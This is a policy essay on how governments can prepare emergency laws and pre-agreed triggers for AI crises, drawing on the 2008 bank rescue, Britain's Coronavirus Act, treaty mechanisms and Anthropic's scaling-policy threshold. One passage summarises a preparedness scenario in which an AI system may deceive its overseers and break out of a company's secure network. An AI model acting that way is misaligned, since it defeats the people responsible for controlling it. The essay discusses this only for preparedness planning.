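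If Moser and Rose's findings on trade apply to AI, two governments should be able to agree faster than 125 governments. But an unwritten understanding gives neither side a text to ratify or hold the other to. Officials would still have to define what counts as a military decision and work out how to check compliance. If they started in November 2026 and took as long as the average regional trade deal, they would finish in March 2029.

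## Measures drafted before they are needed

Negotiating a measure from scratch may take years, but officials can draft one long before anyone is ready to adopt it. The minister still has to decide whether to use a pre-drafted option such as the power-grid order, but officials have already chosen the wording, and lawyers have checked that the minister has the power to issue the order and that it doesn't conflict with other laws. If officials also consulted the hospitals' association, it has had time to explain why 14 days is too short.

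Once AI does the analysis and drafting, preparing a measure in advance mainly saves decision time, because people can do much of the reading, consulting and bargaining early. A draft that legislators and affected groups have already argued over could therefore save months. In the invented 30-month law, AI cut analysis and drafting to less than four days, so a draft that nobody outside the ministry had read would save at most those few days.

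### The American bank rescue of 2008

In early 2008, as losses on American mortgages spread through the banks, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson had staff work on emergency options. After the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed in mid-March, officials Phillip Swagel and Neel Kashkari wrote a memo on what to do if things got worse. According to Bank Director's *Break the Glass*, they called it "Break the Glass: Bank Recapitalization Plan". Swagel (2009) recalls that it went through more than a dozen versions in March and April, during discussions with the Federal Reserve.

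The memo listed four options. The government could buy the banks' bad mortgage assets, insure those assets, buy shares in the banks, or refinance risky mortgages into loans with a government guarantee. One estimate put the banks' likely losses at $250 billion, and the officials had in mind a $500 billion fund.

Every option needed approval from Congress, and the Treasury didn't ask for it. The economy was still growing, and Swagel thought it unimaginable that Congress would provide such a sum. Jester, Nason and Norton, who worked on the rescue at the Treasury, add in *Bank Capital, Phase 1* (2018) that a refused request for emergency powers might have caused the collapse the department wanted to prevent.

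The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008. Five days later, the Treasury sent Congress a three-page proposal for a $700 billion fund to buy mortgage-related assets. One clause barred any court or agency from reviewing the secretary's decisions. The House rejected a negotiated version by 228 to 205 on 29 September, and share prices fell almost 9% that day. McEowen reports in *The Emergency Economic Stabilization Act of 2008* that the Senate passed its own version on 1 October by 74 to 25. The House passed it on 3 October by 263 to 171, and President Bush signed it the same day.

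The three-page proposal grew to 451 pages in 13 days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Approval of bailout comes amid signs that a steep recession is just beginning*. Congress added a special inspector general, an oversight panel and audits, released the money in stages, and put modest limits on executives' pay. It also required firms that sold assets to give the government warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a set price. Senate leaders added some unrelated tax breaks. But Swagel says the bill kept the core of the proposal, which was broad authority to spend $700 billion on troubled assets.

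The Treasury then used that authority to buy bank shares instead of mortgage securities. Banks held more than 20,000 different mortgage securities, and advisers expected that even test auctions would have to wait until December. Buying shares was simpler, and a dollar of new capital could support $8 to $12 of lending, while a dollar spent on assets bought only a dollar's worth. Officials finished the terms for buying shares in four days, and the nine largest banks accepted them on 13 October. Paulson dropped the asset purchases in November. The law permitted the change because it let the secretary, after consulting the head of the Federal Reserve, buy any financial instrument necessary for financial stability.

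In September, then, Treasury staff already knew the main options, including the one they eventually used. They had not settled the terms for buying shares, the design of an auction or any of the questions that Congress bargained over. Swagel, Jester and Jester's colleagues all took part in the work they describe, and nobody knows how much slower the Treasury would have been without the memo.

### Britain's Coronavirus Act

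When COVID-19 arrived, the British government had already drafted a Pandemic Influenza Bill. Officials wrote it in response to lessons from Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of an influenza pandemic held in October 2016. A government statement in Parallel Parliament (2020) says the exercise did not consider other kinds of pandemic or ways to prevent widespread transmission.

The *Pandemic Influenza (Emergency) Bill* (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2020), a draft dated 21 January 2020, has 22 clauses on matters such as emergency registration of nurses, death certificates, school closures and early release of prisoners. *Covid-19* (Hammond and Sweeney, 2020), a Cabinet paper of 9 March, describes how departments adapted the draft. They reconsidered measures they had rejected for influenza, asked what else the new virus might require, and left out anything that could be done under existing law.

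The food ministry also asked to reuse clauses from Operation Yellowhammer, the plan for leaving the European Union without a deal. The clauses would let ministers demand information from food companies that refused to give it voluntarily, and the final act included such a power. A draft written for one emergency can therefore help in a different one.

But officials had not done all the slow work in advance. They wanted retired health workers to return without losing their pensions, and first considered changing the pension rules by regulation. That would have required a public consultation, which they couldn't finish by the week of 23 March, so they put the change in the bill instead. If they had consulted in 2018, an ordinary regulation might have been ready. The paper also proposed state cover for negligence claims against emergency staff. Officials had not yet discussed with insurers how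 claims would work, because that would have meant discussing a confidential clause.

The government introduced the Coronavirus Bill on Thursday 19 March. *The Coronavirus Bill* (Tierney and King, 2020) reports that the bill passed all its Commons stages on Monday 23 March and reached the Lords the next day. The Act, which had 102 sections, became law on 25 March, six days after the bill was introduced. The additions to the influenza draft included powers to restrict gatherings and changes to sick pay.

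The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *COVID-19 and the use and scrutiny of emergency powers* (2021) says that Parliament had only three sitting days to examine any of this, and that the government had never consulted it on the earlier draft. The act did include a two-year sunset clause and a Commons vote every six months on whether to keep it. But William Wragg, who chaired a committee of MPs, complains in Local Government Lawyer's *Parliament was not given enough of a say on Coronavirus Act* that Parliament never got the substantive debate on the act's provisions that ministers had promised.

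The act also lacked the most important measure of the pandemic, the national lockdown. The prime minister announced the first one on 23 March, while the Commons was considering the bill, but the government imposed it in England under powers that Parliament had added to a 1984 public health law in 2008. The influenza draft was mostly about helping services cope once a disease had spread, the situation the exercise had rehearsed.

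A draft can still be useful when unforeseen problems leave a large gap in it. Drafters can try to close such gaps with broad wording, as in the American law's clause on any financial instrument. But an order covering "any model the minister considers dangerous" would fit almost every AI emergency only because it decides almost nothing in advance. Drafters can instead prepare for more situations, as the UK's official inquiry into the pandemic recommended in November 2025. In the passage reproduced in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), the inquiry accepts that no plan can cover everything but says decision-makers react faster when they have considered more scenarios.

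### Keeping a library of drafts current

Few ministries could afford the lawyers to maintain 50 emergency drafts and check each against a hundred scenarios. AI could make this cheap. A library would record each draft's text, the laws and factual assumptions it relies on, who has been consulted and when a person last read it. If a court narrowed the minister's power to suspend a product, an AI system would find every draft that depended on that power and propose new wording. If hospitals began using a different model, the system would flag the clause on hospital exemptions.

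The system would test the drafts by varying the facts of an emergency. For the power-grid fault, it might consider three places where the model could run, open or closed weights, five industries that depend on it, a domestic or foreign developer, and discovery before or after the first attack. That makes 120 combinations. For each one, it would work out whether the order applied, who could enforce it and who would lose a service. It might find that the order works for a cloud service but has no effect on copies already running on customers' machines.

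Testing 50 drafts in this way would take 6,000 tests. If 2% of them revealed a problem, an official who spent ten minutes on each problem would need 20 hours, which is manageable. The tests would miss some problems. Since the model that Le and colleagues tested tended to overlook parties affected indirectly, the ministry should still ask the hospitals' association to check the drafts for problems.

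Exercise Cygnus shows another weakness. If officials tell the system to assume nothing can stop the disease, all 6,000 tests will share that assumption. AI helps most if it also varies the assumptions and if someone outside the ministry can add scenarios that officials find unlikely or embarrassing.

Drafts become outdated as laws, technology and the people in office change. AI can fix outdated references overnight, but if it makes more extensive changes, legislators can struggle to keep up. Suppose there are 50 drafts of 20 pages each. At two minutes a page, a legislator could read them all in about 33 hours, perhaps once a year. If AI rewrote a tenth of the pages every week, reading the changes would take more than three hours a week. The current versions would soon contain clauses that no legislator had seen, and the government would lose the main advantage of preparing early.

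A library of drafts should therefore keep the version people approved and show later changes separately. The system could correct a section number on its own, but changing 14 days to seven for hospitals would need new approval. New legislators would also have to read the drafts, since their predecessors' agreement doesn't mean they agree.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend that governments build and test AI tools for decision-making before an intelligence explosion, and remove rules that needlessly prevent officials from using them. A library of draft measures would be a fairly safe place to begin using these tools, because a mistake does no harm until someone adopts the draft.

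### Plans for an AI emergency

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, proposed that the American government prepare for AI emergencies as it does for terrorism and pandemics. They examined three scenarios: an AI system escapes human control, a foreign power steals a powerful model, and users get around a public model's safeguards and use it to develop biological weapons.

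In the first and most detailed scenario, an AI assistant speeds up a company's research two- to threefold, and its successor speeds it up tenfold. Tests suggest that the new system may soon be able to deceive its overseers and break out of the company's secure network, but the company keeps using it because it fears a less careful competitor. Some employees are worried but don't know whom in government to tell, or whether anyone would take them seriously.

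A draft law is of little use if officials never hear about the danger, so most of the plan's ten recommendations concern detection and organisation, including regular interviews with developers' staff, a hotline with AI experts, auditors inside companies and a dedicated emergency unit. Wasil and colleagues also wanted formal response plans for specific scenarios, triggers for activating those plans, and regular drills. A drill might have shown the British officials in 2018 that they had not discussed negligence claims with insurers.

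The first stage of their scenario no longer looks far-fetched. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, which is close to the scenario's lower figure, although the two don't measure quite the same thing. The federal government has since taken steps that resemble parts of the plan Wasil and colleagues proposed. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for adding AI to existing playbooks for responding to cyberattacks, and the American channel with China for AI incidents serves their aim of fast international warnings. Under the White House accord, companies agreed to hire outside auditors, whereas Wasil and colleagues wanted the government to place auditors inside companies.

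In April 2026, a university student who had interviewed AI safety researchers argued in The Progressive that the United States still had no legislation ready for an AI catastrophe. State laws dealt with routine oversight, and California gave companies 15 days to report a catastrophe. The student called for "prepared legislation on the shelf" that Congress could pass as soon as it had the votes, and for legal authority, established in advance, to shut down a dangerous system. Unlike that authority, a prepared bill would still have to pass both chambers when the crisis came. The three bills put forward in Congress by December are closer to the proposal for advance authority, because their blocking powers would already be in force before a crisis.

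The two historical cases suggest how fast a shelf bill could move. Even with strong political support, the bank rescue took 13 days from proposal to law, and the Coronavirus Act took six days from introduction to law. A week or two would be soon enough to compensate hospitals or fund grid repairs, but too slow to stop people from copying an open-weight model, which they can do within hours of its release.

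### What to write now and what to leave

A government can't prepare for everything, and AI will be better at drafting next year than it is now. MacAskill and Moorhouse think aligned superintelligence (AI that is far more capable than people and does what people intend) could solve some of the problems of an intelligence explosion. But some problems will arrive before it does. Some solutions, such as reforming slow institutions or agreeing beforehand to share power once very advanced AI arrives, will also work only if people start on them early.

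An agreement to share power is easier to reach while nobody knows who will be ahead. Two countries that each have a fair chance of leading may both accept limits on the winner. Once one of them has won, it has much less reason to sign even a well-drafted agreement.

The grid order meets the first condition, because ordinary attackers could exploit the fault long before superintelligence exists. But a list of approved tests written today may be useless in a year, as Amodei found with some of Anthropic's own requirements, and AI could probably write a better list when the order is needed. People have to bargain over how much notice hospitals get and who compensates small firms, so officials should raise those questions early and leave space in the draft for the technical details.

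The same division would have helped in 2008. Congress spent most of the negotiations on executives' pay and warrants, which legislators could have discussed in some form that spring. The auctions were a technical matter. The Treasury had them nearly ready by late October but never used them, so officials preparing them in April would have been working on the wrong part of the plan.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also want people to start early on the legal treatment of AI systems that may deserve moral consideration, and on property claims in space. People can usefully prepare by working out the choices and helping others understand them, so that legislators don't have to learn either subject during a crisis. A finished bill on either would be premature.

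### Who writes the menu

A minister with six hours to act will probably choose from the drafts on file, so whoever wrote them has already ruled out many alternatives, perhaps without meaning to. If the only drafts are a full suspension of an AI model and a voluntary code, the minister may never consider restricting the model to vetted customers.

The bank rescue shows how much this can matter. In September 2008, several economists argued that the government should put capital directly into banks. Swagel says Paulson sincerely intended to buy assets, and that a proposal to buy bank shares would have won no Republican votes in the House. Congress debated and approved a fund that the Treasury had presented as a way to buy mortgage assets, and ten days later the Treasury was buying bank shares. Share purchases were probably the better policy, but many legislators who voted for the fund would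 have voted against them.

In Britain, the measures already drafted had a less visible influence. The Coronavirus Bill had no lockdown clause of its own, so members of Parliament never had to decide how long a lockdown could last or how often they would vote on it. The House of Lords Constitution Committee thinks the government could have included such a clause, and that both Houses were well placed to debate it during the pandemic.

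The committee recommended that governments consult Parliament whenever they draft emergency legislation in future. It pointed to the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, a general emergency law that a joint committee of both Houses had examined in draft. Partly because of that scrutiny, regulations made under the act lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve them. Ministers chose not to use the act in 2020, saying it was a last resort and open to legal challenge. Moosavian, a legal scholar who studied the episode with two colleagues, calls the act the emergency law best suited to the purpose and the least used. The UK government has since agreed to review the act by March 2027 and will consider whether it could serve as a temporary measure while Parliament examines a dedicated bill.

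On consultation, however, the government promised only to "endeavour to provide opportunities", a phrase that a member of the Lords criticised as too vague in Parallel Parliament's *Covid-19 and the Use and Scrutiny of Emergency Powers* (2022). Secrecy is sometimes reasonable, as in April 2008, when news of a bank rescue plan could have frightened investors into withdrawing their money. Publishing a draft order for suspending an unnamed AI model carries much less of that risk, and officials could first remove any details of weaknesses in the grid.

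AI could increase or reduce the number of options a minister considers. With 50 drafts in the library, the minister will ask an AI system for the best three and pay little attention to the other 47. The system may also come from the company whose model the order would suspend. Using a second system from another supplier would reduce that conflict of interest, although both might have learned similar tendencies from similar data.

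A better protection is to let opponents write drafts too. Drafting used to require specialist lawyers, which gave ministries a large advantage over opposition parties and hospital associations. With AI, a hospital association could prepare its own version of the grid order and have it legally checked within days. If the library had to store rival versions, each with a page by its author criticizing the others, the minister could read three of those pages in six minutes. The ministry would still control which version came first in the file, so the library's rules should also set the sequence.

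## Procedures and triggers agreed in advance

Good drafts are of little use if ministers spend three weeks arguing over whether to meet. They may disagree about whether a fault in an AI model is serious enough for the cabinet, who should attend and when they have to decide. A procedure agreed in advance settles these questions. It has a trigger, a body that judges whether the trigger has occurred, a deadline and a consequence.

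In the power-grid case, if government testers judge that a model has failed, the safety committee has 48 hours to vote, and the model is suspended unless the committee decides otherwise. Suppose the committee has seven members and needs four votes to do anything. Three favour suspension, three oppose it and one is ill. The model goes offline until four members agree on something else, so the opponents have to offer a deal, perhaps continued access for hospitals only. Without the default, the model would stay online and the opponents would have no reason to compromise.

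### MacAskill's one-month convention

William MacAskill's *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion*, published by Forethought in January 2026, proposes a much more ambitious procedure. MacAskill describes the paper as work in progress. The start of an intelligence explosion would trigger the procedure. A panel of leading experts would decide whether the explosion had started, using tests of AI ability, AI investment figures and macroeconomic indicators as guidelines.

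The panel could easily choose the wrong moment. If it waited too long, AI might already threaten a catastrophe, or one country might be so far ahead that it could ignore its rivals. MacAskill wants the convention to meet while other countries can still credibly threaten to steal model files, withhold essential equipment or even retaliate with nuclear weapons. But if the panel acted too early, politicians wouldn't believe anything unusual was about to happen, and delegates would have weaker AI tools to help them deliberate.

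The United States would promise in advance to pause development of the most advanced AI for one month once the panel made its finding, and it would hold the convention during that month. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and avoided aggressive acts such as stealing model files. The delegates would draft treaties on further AI development, who may have superintelligence, new weapons, resources in space and the oceans, the rights of digital beings, and how to protect democracy and people's incomes once human labour is obsolete. MacAskill expects the United States would still make the main decisions, as it did in drafting the UN Charter, because otherwise it would be unlikely to take part.

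A set starting point has a political advantage. AI progress speeds up gradually, so politicians don't have to respond on any particular day. A formal finding creates a day when they do, and think tanks and campaigners can prepare for it. The finding might also shorten the public argument that Cotra expects before people accept that an intelligence explosion has begun. But Cotra doubts that anyone would listen to a small government office, and a panel would have the same problem unless people already trusted its members.

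One month is very short for this agenda. MacAskill gives about ten example subjects, so delegates who took them in turn would have about three days for each. The regional trade agreements in Moser and Rose's sample took an average of 28 months to negotiate. MacAskill replies that people often draft most of a new country's constitution before its convention meets, and that planning an AI convention would encourage similar preparation. Delegates could also use AI help and extend the month if needed. However, MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt elsewhere that even superintelligent AI would shorten treaty negotiations much. The delegates would probably do best to sign texts that governments had nearly settled beforehand and to postpone irreversible steps, such as claims on resources in space. Governments would then have to ratify the treaties, which could take years unless they applied provisionally.

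The leading country may also see no reason to stop. MacAskill thinks the United States would gain something from a pause, because rivals with a seat at the convention would have less reason to steal its models, interrupt its chip supply or attack first. Political leaders might also fear what an intelligence explosion would do to their own power. If they still refused to pause, AI researchers could form a union whose members agreed to stop work unless the government kept its promise. Such a strike would be hard to organise, particularly at companies whose staff own valuable shares.

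Even if the convention produced good treaties, the United States might soon be powerful enough to ignore them. MacAskill suggests that it may choose to comply anyway, or that the treaties could require further AI development to take place in an international project. Only the second would give other countries much protection, because they would have some control over the AI itself.

The plan also depends on how quickly the intelligence explosion develops, known as the speed of take-off. Suppose the panel needs a month to reach a finding and delegates need another month to assemble. If technology is advancing ten times faster than before, 20 months of change at the old pace will happen before the first session. If take-off lasts only days or weeks, the delegates will arrive after the most important events are over. MacAskill thinks such a fast take-off is very unlikely and expects one lasting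 several months to a few years. Governments could agree to begin the pause on the day of the finding, which would remove the second month's delay but not the first. MacAskill sees no significant harm in holding the convention even if take-off is slow enough for ordinary politics to cope.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum version of the Forethought note is less sure that a slow take-off would be harmless. Governments might neglect dangers that build up gradually while they wait for an explosion that never comes, or the panel might declare an explosion because AI had passed a benchmark, even though progress wasn't exploding. The commenter also sees an advantage in scepticism, because countries may promise more if they think they will never have to keep the promise. But a government that signed for this reason would also be quick to look for a way out.

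MacAskill thinks the strongest alternative to the convention is to pass ordinary regulation now. Legislators wouldn't have to rush the work into a month, but they would know less about what was coming and have weaker AI tools. The two plans are compatible, and rules already in force would shorten the convention's agenda. A one-month pause requires the leading country to be more than a month ahead, and the size of that lead limits how long delegates could extend the pause without a wider agreement to slow AI development.

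### A year-long convention of the world's people

Lukas Finnveden sketched a different convention in Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024). Once AI reached a specified level of ability, countries would call a constitutional convention to decide how to handle the rest of the intelligence explosion and what should come after it. The first round might last a year and have 1,000 participants, divided among countries in proportion to population. They would use approval voting, in which each person votes for every option they find acceptable and the option with the most votes wins.

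At current population levels, India and China would each send more than 170 people and the United States about 42. Finnveden leaves open whether governments would choose their participants or each country would pick them at random. Random selection would make the convention more like a citizens' assembly, while government delegates would make it more like ordinary diplomacy.

Finnveden's version would have a better claim to legitimacy than MacAskill's, because the result would bind people everywhere and they would all have a proportionate say. It also allows enough time for participants to go home, consult others and change their minds. But the country with the most advanced AI would give 96% of the votes to everyone else and have to hold back for a year for the votes to matter. If it carried on at ten times the old pace, ten years' worth of change would happen before the first round ended.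 Finnveden accepts that countries would also need a technical way to verify that their rivals had slowed down, which researchers are still working on. MacAskill considered giving other countries more power and decided it would make the plan much less likely to happen.

### Deadlines that Congress set for itself and for others

The United States tried automatic consequences in the Budget Control Act of August 2011, which followed a dispute over the government's borrowing limit. The act gave a committee of six Democrats and six Republicans until 23 November to agree on ways to reduce the deficit. If Congress didn't then pass at least $1.2 trillion in savings over a decade, spending cuts of that size, including lower interest costs, would start in January 2013, split equally between defence and other programmes. Legislators designed the cuts to be so unwelcome to both parties that the committee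 would have to reach a deal.

The 2011 congressional deficit committee failed to agree on a plan despite the threat of automatic cuts, and announced this two days before its deadline. Republicans disliked defence cuts but disliked tax increases more, while Democrats would not accept benefit cuts without tax increases. The automatic cuts were still 13 months away, with an election in between. Congress postponed them by two months, and $85 billion of cuts for 2013 began in March. When the cuts forced air traffic controllers to take unpaid leave in April and delayed flights, both chambers passed a fix within a week. Four later budget deals raised the spending limits, and the 2018 deal set them above their level before the automatic cuts.

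The trigger did cut spending in 2013. But it failed to force an agreement, because the people under pressure could cancel the cuts whenever the cuts became painful enough.

Congress had more success in 1984, when it set deadlines for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). A 1976 law had required the EPA to write its main rules on hazardous waste within 18 months, but the agency took until 1980. The Environmental and Energy Study Institute and the Environmental Law Institute found in 1985 that the EPA had met only about 14% of the deadlines in its environmental statutes. To prevent further delays, the 1984 law required the agency to set treatment standards for hundreds of wastes in stages and added default rules, known as hammers, that would apply if it missed a deadline. At two of the stages, the hammers only partially restricted putting the waste in landfills. The final hammer, set for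 8 May 1990, would ban putting any listed waste without a standard into the ground unless the disposal site had shown that the waste would not escape.

The EPA signed the last set of standards on 8 May 1990. Companies usually gain time when a regulator is slow, but the default would have left chemical manufacturers with no legal place to put their waste, so they needed the agency to finish. Only Congress could repeal the default, and industry would have had to persuade both chambers. The speed had a drawback, since a federal appeals court rejected parts of the final rule in 1992.

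In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, Kornbluh (2026) cites the hazardous waste law as a model for a new AI agency, which would have specific duties, firm deadlines and default rules that applied if it missed a deadline. Kornbluh also describes a plan by Senator Mark Kelly that would give agencies six months to publish safety standards for different levels of AI hazard. If Congress added a default that barred companies from releasing models at the highest levels until the standards were ready, developers would want the agency to finish on time, whereas they would benefit from delay if the default let them release what they liked.

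The main difficulty in copying the law is that Congress knew in 1984 which wastes it was regulating, and the EPA already had a list of them. There is no list of next year's AI models, so a default for AI would have to describe the models it covered by their abilities. Someone would then have to judge whether a new model fitted the description before the default could apply.

### International rules that avoid a new treaty

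Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, expert panels assess the evidence at least every four years. Governments can then tighten the treaty's limits by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. The new limits bind every member about six months after formal notice, without ratification, including governments that voted against them.

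Two decisions made at a meeting in London in June 1990 allow a direct comparison with the ordinary method. Governments agreed that developed countries would end production of the main ozone-damaging chemicals by 2000, where the original treaty had required only a 50% cut. Because these chemicals were already on the treaty's list, the change counted as an adjustment and took effect in March 1991, after about eight months. Governments also added new chemicals to the list, which required an amendment that countries had to ratify. The amendment took effect in August 1992, after about 25 months, and only for countries that had ratified it. In late 1992, another adjustment moved the main deadline from 2000 to 1996.

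Governments have always adjusted the limits by consensus, so none has had to obey an adjustment it voted against. The possibility of a vote may have encouraged compromise, but it helped less than other conditions did. Companies were developing substitutes, a fund paid poorer countries' costs, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Governments had also agreed in advance only to changes in the amounts and dates for chemicals they already regulated, and had kept the right to refuse new subjects. An AI treaty could similarly let an expert body's findings trigger a quick cut in a computing limit, but require ratification for any new kind of restriction. Nearly all of MacAskill's ten subjects would need ratification.

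The UN's "snapback" of sanctions on Iran used a default rule to get around the veto in the Security Council. In 2015 the Council lifted its sanctions as part of a deal limiting Iran's nuclear programme. Any participant in the deal could complain that another was seriously breaking it. The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted, or they would return. Russia or China could normally have vetoed new sanctions, but under snapback a veto could only help bring sanctions back, by blocking that resolution.

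Britain, France and Germany complained on 28 August 2025, with little time left before the clause was due to expire on 18 October. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted failed on 19 September, with four votes in favour and nine against, and the sanctions returned on schedule just over a week later. The European Union promptly restored its own measures. Iran, Russia and China called the process unlawful, partly because they thought the European countries had broken the deal themselves and had not completed its procedure for resolving disputes.

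The procedure bound the Council, in that Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning. They could still refuse to apply them, and a default rule cannot prevent this unless other countries are willing to enforce it. An earlier attempt failed more completely. In 2020, two years after leaving the deal, the United States tried to start the same procedure, arguing that the Council's resolution still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the other 14 members disagreed or declined to support the move, and when the 30 days ended, almost all countries acted as though the sanctions had not returned.

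The American promise at the centre of MacAskill's plan most resembles the 2011 budget trigger. If the president or Congress makes the promise and later finds the pause too burdensome, either may be able to withdraw it. A statute that imposed the pause on companies as soon as the panel made its finding would be stronger, because the companies would need a majority in both chambers to escape it. Congress's usual slowness would help keep the pause in place, but the quick fix for air traffic delays shows that legislators can act fast when enough influential people are inconvenienced. A halt at the country's most valuable companies would inconvenience many such people.

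### China's four phases

China already has a general emergency procedure that could apply to AI. Its Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases: preventing and preparing for emergencies, watching for warning signs, containing harm and rescuing people, and rebuilding. Officials have used this system for natural disasters, serious accidents and epidemics. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes how the government is extending it to AI. A national emergency plan of February 2025 listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area to monitor. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued guidelines that apply the four phases to generative AI services and sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity.

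These guidelines mainly respond to incidents, such as tampering with a model or a cyberattack that used AI. An incident is a relatively clear trigger, since officials can usually confirm that an attack happened, but it comes after the harm has started. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to add earlier triggers based on what a model can do. Developers would test their models for dangerous abilities and specify in advance what protections each result would require.

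The non-profit Shanghai AI Laboratory has published a voluntary framework of this kind with the social enterprise Concordia AI. Its "yellow lines" call for extra protection and oversight, and its "red lines" can lead to limits on further development or release. Few Chinese companies have done anything similar in public. A survey by Concordia AI found that only three of 13 developers had published results of risk tests. Three Chinese companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. Zhang and colleagues note that none of them had done so, though some Western companies had also broken the promise.

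The Chinese government can act quickly without such thresholds. After an AI agent called OpenClaw spread through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026, central regulators soon restricted its use in state-owned firms and government agencies because of concerns about data security. This is evidence that officials can respond to a visible problem in software they control access to. It is weaker evidence that they would stop a state-favoured company from training a model that had not yet harmed anyone.

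### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic has already determined that it met a threshold close to the one MacAskill had in mind, its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said so on 10 November 2026 in a filing for its planned share sale. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

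Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, gives two ways to meet the threshold. The first is that AI models become able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects progress in AI capabilities at twice both the pace it would expect without significant AI help and the fastest sustained pace it had seen without such help. The second also requires that automated research plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and that the trend seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

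Doubling the pace of progress means making two years' progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years would bring an 81-fold gain, so to double the pace, the company would need roughly that much in a single year.

Anthropic had been close to the threshold for months. The public version of its August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of 15 July may already have crossed the threshold, although Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers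 at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they hadn't. On 2 November Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Four days later, Cotra argued that Anthropic had already met it, citing METR's estimate that the pace had roughly doubled.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two models on 9 November, the day before the filing. In the technical report on Mythos 5.2, the company said it did not think the model met the threshold, but was uncertain. This is consistent with the filing, because a company's research can be accelerating even if no single released model accounts for it. But a minister who had read only one of the documents could easily have been wrong about whether the trigger had occurred.

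The consequences of reaching this threshold are mild, and the policy doesn't require a pause. Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of whether its models behave as intended, and risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews. Anthropic recommends stronger measures for the whole industry, including security against the most capable governments, but says it can't commit to taking them on its own.

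Anthropic promises to delay development in some circumstances. One is when it has developed, or is about to develop, a model that crosses the threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then have to make a strong case that it had contained the catastrophic risks before going further. Anthropic would struggle to show that it was so far ahead, because OpenAI and Google also develop leading models. In the filing, the company said it was still evaluating the implications of its determination and would publish further reports. Its policy requires a risk report every three to six months, so the next full one is due by February 2027.

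### How Anthropic's threshold changed

Anthropic rewrote its thresholds several times before it met this one. In the first version of its policy, in September 2023, the company committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The company could always revise the policy, but *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee, says readers tended to mistake the policy for a binding promise.

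In October 2024, Anthropic turned a threshold for AI that could copy itself and act independently into a checkpoint for further testing, and added a threshold for AI research. It also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six. Anthropic (2026) records that its latest tests had run three days late, and says the longer interval would avoid hurried work. In March 2025, it split the AI research threshold into two levels, the lower of which covered AI that could do all the work of a junior researcher. By February 2026, Anthropic was reporting that confidently ruling out that a model had reached this level was increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgement than the company would like.

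Later that month, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and dropped the general commitment to pause. It argued that if one developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Zhang and colleagues quote METR's policy director, who worried that without clear thresholds, risk might rise so gradually that nobody reacted.

Anthropic then narrowed the new threshold twice. The February wording described fitting two years of AI progress into one, which some readers took to mean doubling the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant doubling the pace of AI capabilities. That threshold is much higher, because Cotra estimates that doubling the pace of capabilities requires at least four to nine times as much research labour. Under the productivity reading, Anthropic would probably have met the threshold well before November.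 In July, it specified that the threshold would not apply if AI only offset a slowdown. For example, if progress without AI would have fallen to half its old pace because the easy discoveries were gone, AI could double that pace without making progress faster than before.

Anthropic had good reasons for some of these changes. It wants the threshold to identify the start of rapid self-improvement, which an AI that only keeps progress steady may not cause. The company also published the changes with explanations and eventually announced that it had met the revised threshold. But it wrote the trigger, judged whether it had occurred, held most of the evidence and chose the consequence. An agency with this much control over its own deadline would never face a hammer. Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy and must consult a trust that elects most of the board's members, but no outside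 body can stop a revision.

Anthropic thinks it would be best for third parties to govern all the leading developers and judge their safety arguments. Competitors would then have to follow the same rules, which would address Anthropic's reason for dropping the pause.

### Precise and vague triggers

A precise trigger is hard to dispute, but it can miss the danger it was written for. The computing thresholds in some current rules do this when developers improve a model by means other than more computing. The measurement may also be less precise than the threshold. METR's interval for Anthropic's acceleration runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so people could agree on a threshold of two and still disagree about whether the company had reached it.

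Measurements of progress also arrive late, because by the time tests show faster improvement in models, the research that produced them is finished. In its November filings, Anthropic admitted that it had in the past noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. Allowing a finding based on expected progress avoids this delay but makes the trigger less precise, because outsiders have to judge a forecast. Zinner notes that the filing didn't specify which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

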